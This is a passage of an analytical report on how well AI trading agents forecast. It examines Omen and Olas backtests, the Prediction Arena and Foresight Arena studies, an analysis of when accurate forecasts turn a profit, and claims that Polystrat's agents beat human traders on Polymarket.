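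One commenter called a percentage growth target meaningless on its own, because a site with ten transactions a day could easily grow by 500%. Agents could also meet Omen's target without any new people visiting the site, a weakness the commenter didn't raise. The team accepted the commenter's criticism and promised to record usage at the end of 2024 and set new targets for 2025.

Others objected to the terms. Half of the $400,000 was for two stages of work the team had already finished or nearly finished, and one group of reviewers argued that paying for past work shifted the risk to GnosisDAO. They wanted payment in installments tied to results such as new users, transaction volume or the performance of the AI agents. Another commenter said GnosisDAO should own a substantial share of anything it paid for, but the team thought it was too early to settle that. One critic attacked the team's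 record with earlier grants from DXdao, and Venky responded with a list of products the team had launched. A Gnosis AI developer praised the site, and some participants supported the grant but asked for a closer partnership.

According to Gnosis' *Governance Process*, a proposal like this normally goes through a forum poll and then a formal vote on Snapshot, a voting website. Venky and colleagues posted GIP-113 as a draft, and its forum poll shows no voters. It is unclear whether GnosisDAO paid any of the grant.

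## How the evidence compares with other tests of AI forecasting

Before an agent bets real money, its developers can backtest its forecasting tool by trying it on old questions with known answers. Valory backtested the tools that prediction brokers use, and Olas published the results as a leaderboard of accuracy and cost. The questions come from Autocast, a dataset published in 2022 with the paper *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. Valory kept only questions with 5 to 20 working links to background pages. It left out pages of under 1,000 words and sites that are hard to copy, such as Twitter.

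Olas describes seven kinds of tool. The simplest uses only a prompt, without web access. Others search through web pages, write a research report first, or call the model again to reason about what they found. One research tool, running on the open model Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, appears to have answered 246 of 311 questions correctly, or 79%, at about three cents a question. The leaderboard lists its accuracy as 78.3%, and the mismatch is unexplained. The margin of error on 311 questions is about 4.5 points either way, so a lead of two or three points over another tool could easily be due to chance.

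A more serious problem, which Olas itself warns about, is that the models may have seen the answers in training, because the questions end in 2022. Olas suggests using the scores only to compare tools, but even that is risky because a model with more recent training data may have memorized more answers. The saved web pages may also reveal answers. Valory collected Wikipedia articles through a library that returns the current version, so an article about an election may name the winner.

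Live markets avoid this fault because a model can't have memorized the result of an event that hasn't happened. In this respect, Omen is a much better test than the backtest. The backtest's 79% matches the hit rate that Olas reported for Omen in November 2024 without giving a method. The match may be a coincidence, and it isn't evidence that either figure is right.

### Models trading against people

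Omen's agents mostly bet against other agents in subsidized pools. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exchanges where people trade. Six of the strongest models of the time each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its holdings and a summary of its past wins and losses, and could then search the web and place trades. All six had the same prompt, tools and 29 series of markets, and none could put more than 15% of its account into one market. From February 9 they also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose any market.

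| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi win rate | Polymarket return | Polymarket win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% | no trades |

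The win rates cover only positions a model held until the market settled. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of these but still lost more money than GLM-4.7, which won 10.5%. Grok made only 18 trades there, so its win rate is based on very few results, but the contrast suggests that Omen's 68% is not a reliable sign of profit.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was the main cause of success. Their Kalshi results support this only loosely, since GLM-4.7 lost the least with the fourth-best win rate. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and most models lost money on average when they did. Early exits are expensive because a contract that costs 50 cents might sell for only 48, an immediate loss of 4%. Some of the losses therefore probably come from trading costs rather than poor forecasts, but Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two because they didn't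 score the models' probabilities.

The Kalshi test was also narrower than its list of topics suggests, because between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions concerned the weather. Correlated positions can settle together, which makes the results depend heavily on the end date. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6 and would have been the clear winner if the study had ended then, but on February 11 it lost 9% of its account in about five hours.

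Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with the individual results, because the models were already down 13.8% on average by February 14 and finished down 24.0%. The models also traded much less on Polymarket, and the average there counts one model that never traded as a return of zero. Four newer models traded simulated money on both exchanges, but only for three days.

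Even so, *Prediction Arena* has two advantages over Omen's records. On Kalshi, the six models could choose from the same markets, so differences between them can't come from one model having access to easier questions. But each model decided what to trade, so they didn't all answer the same questions. The models also had to beat prices set by traders risking their own money.

### Scoring the probabilities

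*Foresight Arena*, by Maksym Nechepurenko and Pavel Shuvalov, tests forecasting without trading. In each round, every agent gives probabilities for the same set of about seven yes-or-no markets from Polymarket. Each agent first posts a coded fingerprint of its forecasts to a blockchain and reveals the forecasts after the deadline, so no agent can copy another's forecasts or change its own afterwards. A smart contract then calculates each agent's Brier score and subtracts it from the Brier score of the market price at the deadline.

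Suppose the price is 0.60, the agent's forecast is 0.80 and the event happens. The price's Brier score is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent has an edge of 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.36 and 0.64, and the edge is −0.28. An agent that copies the price always has an edge of zero. This makes the price a much harder baseline to beat than random guessing, which has an expected Brier score of about 0.33 when the guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

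Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also split the Brier score into parts, using a method from weather forecasting. One part measures calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Another measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who always gives the average rate is well calibrated but doesn't separate them at all. Omen's hit rate can't show whether forecasts are poorly calibrated or separate events poorly.

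*Foresight Arena* reports results from a computer simulation with placeholder model names, although its April 2026 abstract describes a live evaluation of five leading models and a random baseline over 50 rounds. Three of the five simulated "models" had access to the true probabilities with some noise added, so their small lead over the market is not evidence about real AI. A revised abstract from May describes the simulation correctly and promises live results later.

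If an agent's forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 points, a test needs about 350 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 to detect an edge of 0.01. An edge of 0.02 is large, because an agent whose forecasts differed from the price by 15 points and were exactly right would average 0.0225. If Omen's latest 10,000 bets are worth about 1,200 independent forecasts, they could be used to detect an edge of roughly 0.011, provided somebody had recorded the forecast probabilities and prices.

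ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, already records probabilities and compares models with people. It continually draws new questions from prediction markets and public databases, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the results. The answers aren't known when the models forecast, which rules out the leak in the Autocast backtest. *Foresight Arena* cites early results from 2024, in which the best models had a Brier score of 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.096. The models were of the GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, so their scores are a baseline for later models and don't measure current ability.

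More recent evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for bots and professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026*, its synthesis of these tournaments and other analyses, reports that the professionals were still ahead of the bots. The bots did better than the public and came close to the combined forecast of Metaculus' users.

No published forecasting study appears to use Omen's data. ForecastBench draws its market questions from sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and the trading studies use Kalshi and Polymarket. Researchers who want to compare forecasts against a strong market price have reason to prefer those markets to Omen's small pools.

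### When a good forecast makes money

Even in a market without fees, a forecaster's profit may not reflect their accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 0.60, the price is 0.50 and a forecaster puts the chance at 0.90. The price is much closer to the true chance, but the forecaster still makes an average of 0.10 on each Yes token bought at 0.50, because the forecast and the true chance are both above the price.

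Gu and colleagues derive a formula for what happens when a trader bets more the further its forecast is from the price. With the Brier score, the trader buys tokens in proportion to the gap. The expected profit then has three parts:

expected profit = accuracy edge + disagreement − cost of moving the price

In the example, the accuracy edge is 0.10² − 0.30² = −0.08. The disagreement term, which is the squared gap between forecast and price, is 0.40² = 0.16. If the bet doesn't move the price, the expected profit is 0.08. Under this rule, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price has a positive expected profit as long as the disagreement term covers the cost of moving the price. Gu and colleagues prove that essentially no other way of sizing bets guarantees this. Simpler rules, such as betting only on the outcome with the largest gap, can lose money even when the forecast is better than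 the market's.

The third term, the cost of moving the price, depends on the market's design. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which list other traders' offers, and a small bet against a large offer hardly moves the price. An automated market maker raises the price with every purchase. If a trader buys until the price equals its forecast, the cost of moving the price exactly cancels the disagreement term. Only the accuracy edge remains, so the trader profits on average only if its forecast is better than the starting price.

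Omen's market maker fits this result, but it has its own way of scoring accuracy. For a pool that opened at 0.50 with funding F, a trader who moves the Yes price from q to p makes the following profit if Yes occurs, before fees:

F × (√((1 − q)/q) − √((1 − p)/p))

If No occurs, both fractions are inverted. This amounts to a penalty of √((1 − p)/p) for a forecast of p when the event happens, and √(p/(1 − p)) when it doesn't. The rule penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. A wrong forecast of 0.99 receives about ten times the penalty of a forecast of 0.50, compared with about seven times under the logarithmic score and four times under the Brier score.

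An agent can therefore have a better Brier score than the market price and still lose money on Omen. In the earlier example of a 10 xDAI pool, a trader who moved the Yes price from 0.50 to 0.90 paid 20 xDAI for 26.67 tokens. Suppose an agent makes this trade because its forecast is 0.90. If the true chance is 0.72, the forecast is more accurate than the opening price, but the tokens are worth only 19.20 xDAI on average.

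With a true chance of 0.60, as in the example from Gu and colleagues, the same purchase loses 4 xDAI on average, or 20% of the stake. But if the agent makes the same poor forecast and stakes only 1 xDAI, it gets 1.87 tokens after a 2% fee, worth 1.12 xDAI on average, a 12% gain. Profits on Omen therefore can't be converted into a measure of accuracy without knowing how each agent chose its stakes.

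Gu and colleagues tested their betting rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using past prices on Kalshi and Polymarket and assuming that bets don't move the price. The table shows five versions they selected from the top performers and gives each part of the return as a percentage of the money staked. The letters mark different prompts.

| Model | Accuracy edge | Disagreement | Simulated return |
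|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% |

The first three beat the market price, which is good evidence that recent models can add something to what traders already know. The two GPT-5.5 versions were less accurate than the price but still showed a return, although the result for version C could easily be luck. Most of the models Gu and colleagues tested lost money. The returns would shrink on Omen, where a bet of a few dollars can move the price a long way.

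Returns depended heavily on the size of the bets. Full Kelly betting lost nearly the whole budget with four of the five versions in the table, but made more than 1,200% with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of Gnosis' agents also uses a Kelly formula, but it limits the size of each bet, which protects it from the most extreme losses.

Gu and colleagues then gave a Gemini 3-based trading agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It made 236 trades in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a return of 80% after fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Its win rate was 50.9%, well below Omen's hit rate.

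In *Prediction Arena*, a version of the same model lost 30.5% on the same exchange. Gu and colleagues used a different betting rule and excluded markets with unclear rules or on topics that language models tend to forecast badly. Either change could explain much of the gap, and so could luck in such a short trial. They present the pilot only as a check that their method can work with real fees and limited liquidity. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm, which has an interest in showing that skilled forecasters can make money on its exchange.

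### Do Polystrat's agents beat humans?

Olas has its own agent, Polystrat, on Polymarket, a market where people trade. Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026) announced it on February 9. Users fund the agent and can give it a strategy in plain English, and it then trades by itself. Polystrat's results could be better evidence of forecasting ability than Omenstrat's, because Polymarket uses an order book and attracts far more money than Omen.

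The claim that these agents beat humans comes from *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, a CoinDesk article from March 15, 2026. In it, Valory's chief executive, David Minarsch, said that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, against "less than half that number for human participants". The article doesn't give the number of agents, the source of the human figure or the exact period, which can't have been much longer than a month. It also doesn't specify whether profit includes the OLAS rewards that Polystrat users can earn.

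Minarsch's comparison implies that fewer than 19% of human traders make money. Estimates for Polymarket vary widely:

- Andrey Sergeenkov, a blockchain researcher, found that 84.1% of 2.5 million wallets had lost money, according to Blockport's *Most Polymarket Traders Lose Money; 0.04% Took $3.7B*. At most 16% were in profit.
- Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports on research by Pat Akey and colleagues in which 70.8% of users had lost money. At most 29% were in profit.
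- *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes an analysis that put 32% of accounts in profit. Only 3% had results too consistent to put down to luck.
- Pew Research Center's *A majority of Polymarket users placed fewer than 100 trades* covers 11,989 accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026. It shows that 56% lost money, so up to 44% were in profit.

Only Sergeenkov's estimate supports "less than half". According to Blockport, Sergeenkov said his figure is higher than an earlier academic estimate of about 70% because he adjusts for wallet splits and merges, which can otherwise make an address look more profitable. Pew's period is closest in length to Polystrat's first month, and Pew's figure may be higher than Polystrat's 37%. But the two periods don't overlap, and accounts that broke even could lower Pew's share of winners.

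None of these groups consists only of humans. The CoinDesk article cites an estimate that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that a wallet may not represent one person, since one trader may use several and several people may share one.

The share of accounts in profit is also a poor measure of skill, because betting on favorites can raise it just as it raises a hit rate. Minarsch told crypto.news the same month that the Polystrat agents as a group had not broken even, so the losers had lost more than the winners gained. The article's other headline number is a return of 376% on one trade, which any winning token bought for 21 cents would earn. A few such wins are to be expected among the more than 4,200 trades made in the first month.

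Olas could test the claim properly by matching each agent with human accounts that started trading in the same weeks and placed a similar number of bets of similar size. Comparing their returns, excluding token rewards, would show whether the agents did better. If they did, comparing the agents' probabilities with the prices they paid would show whether better forecasts were the reason.
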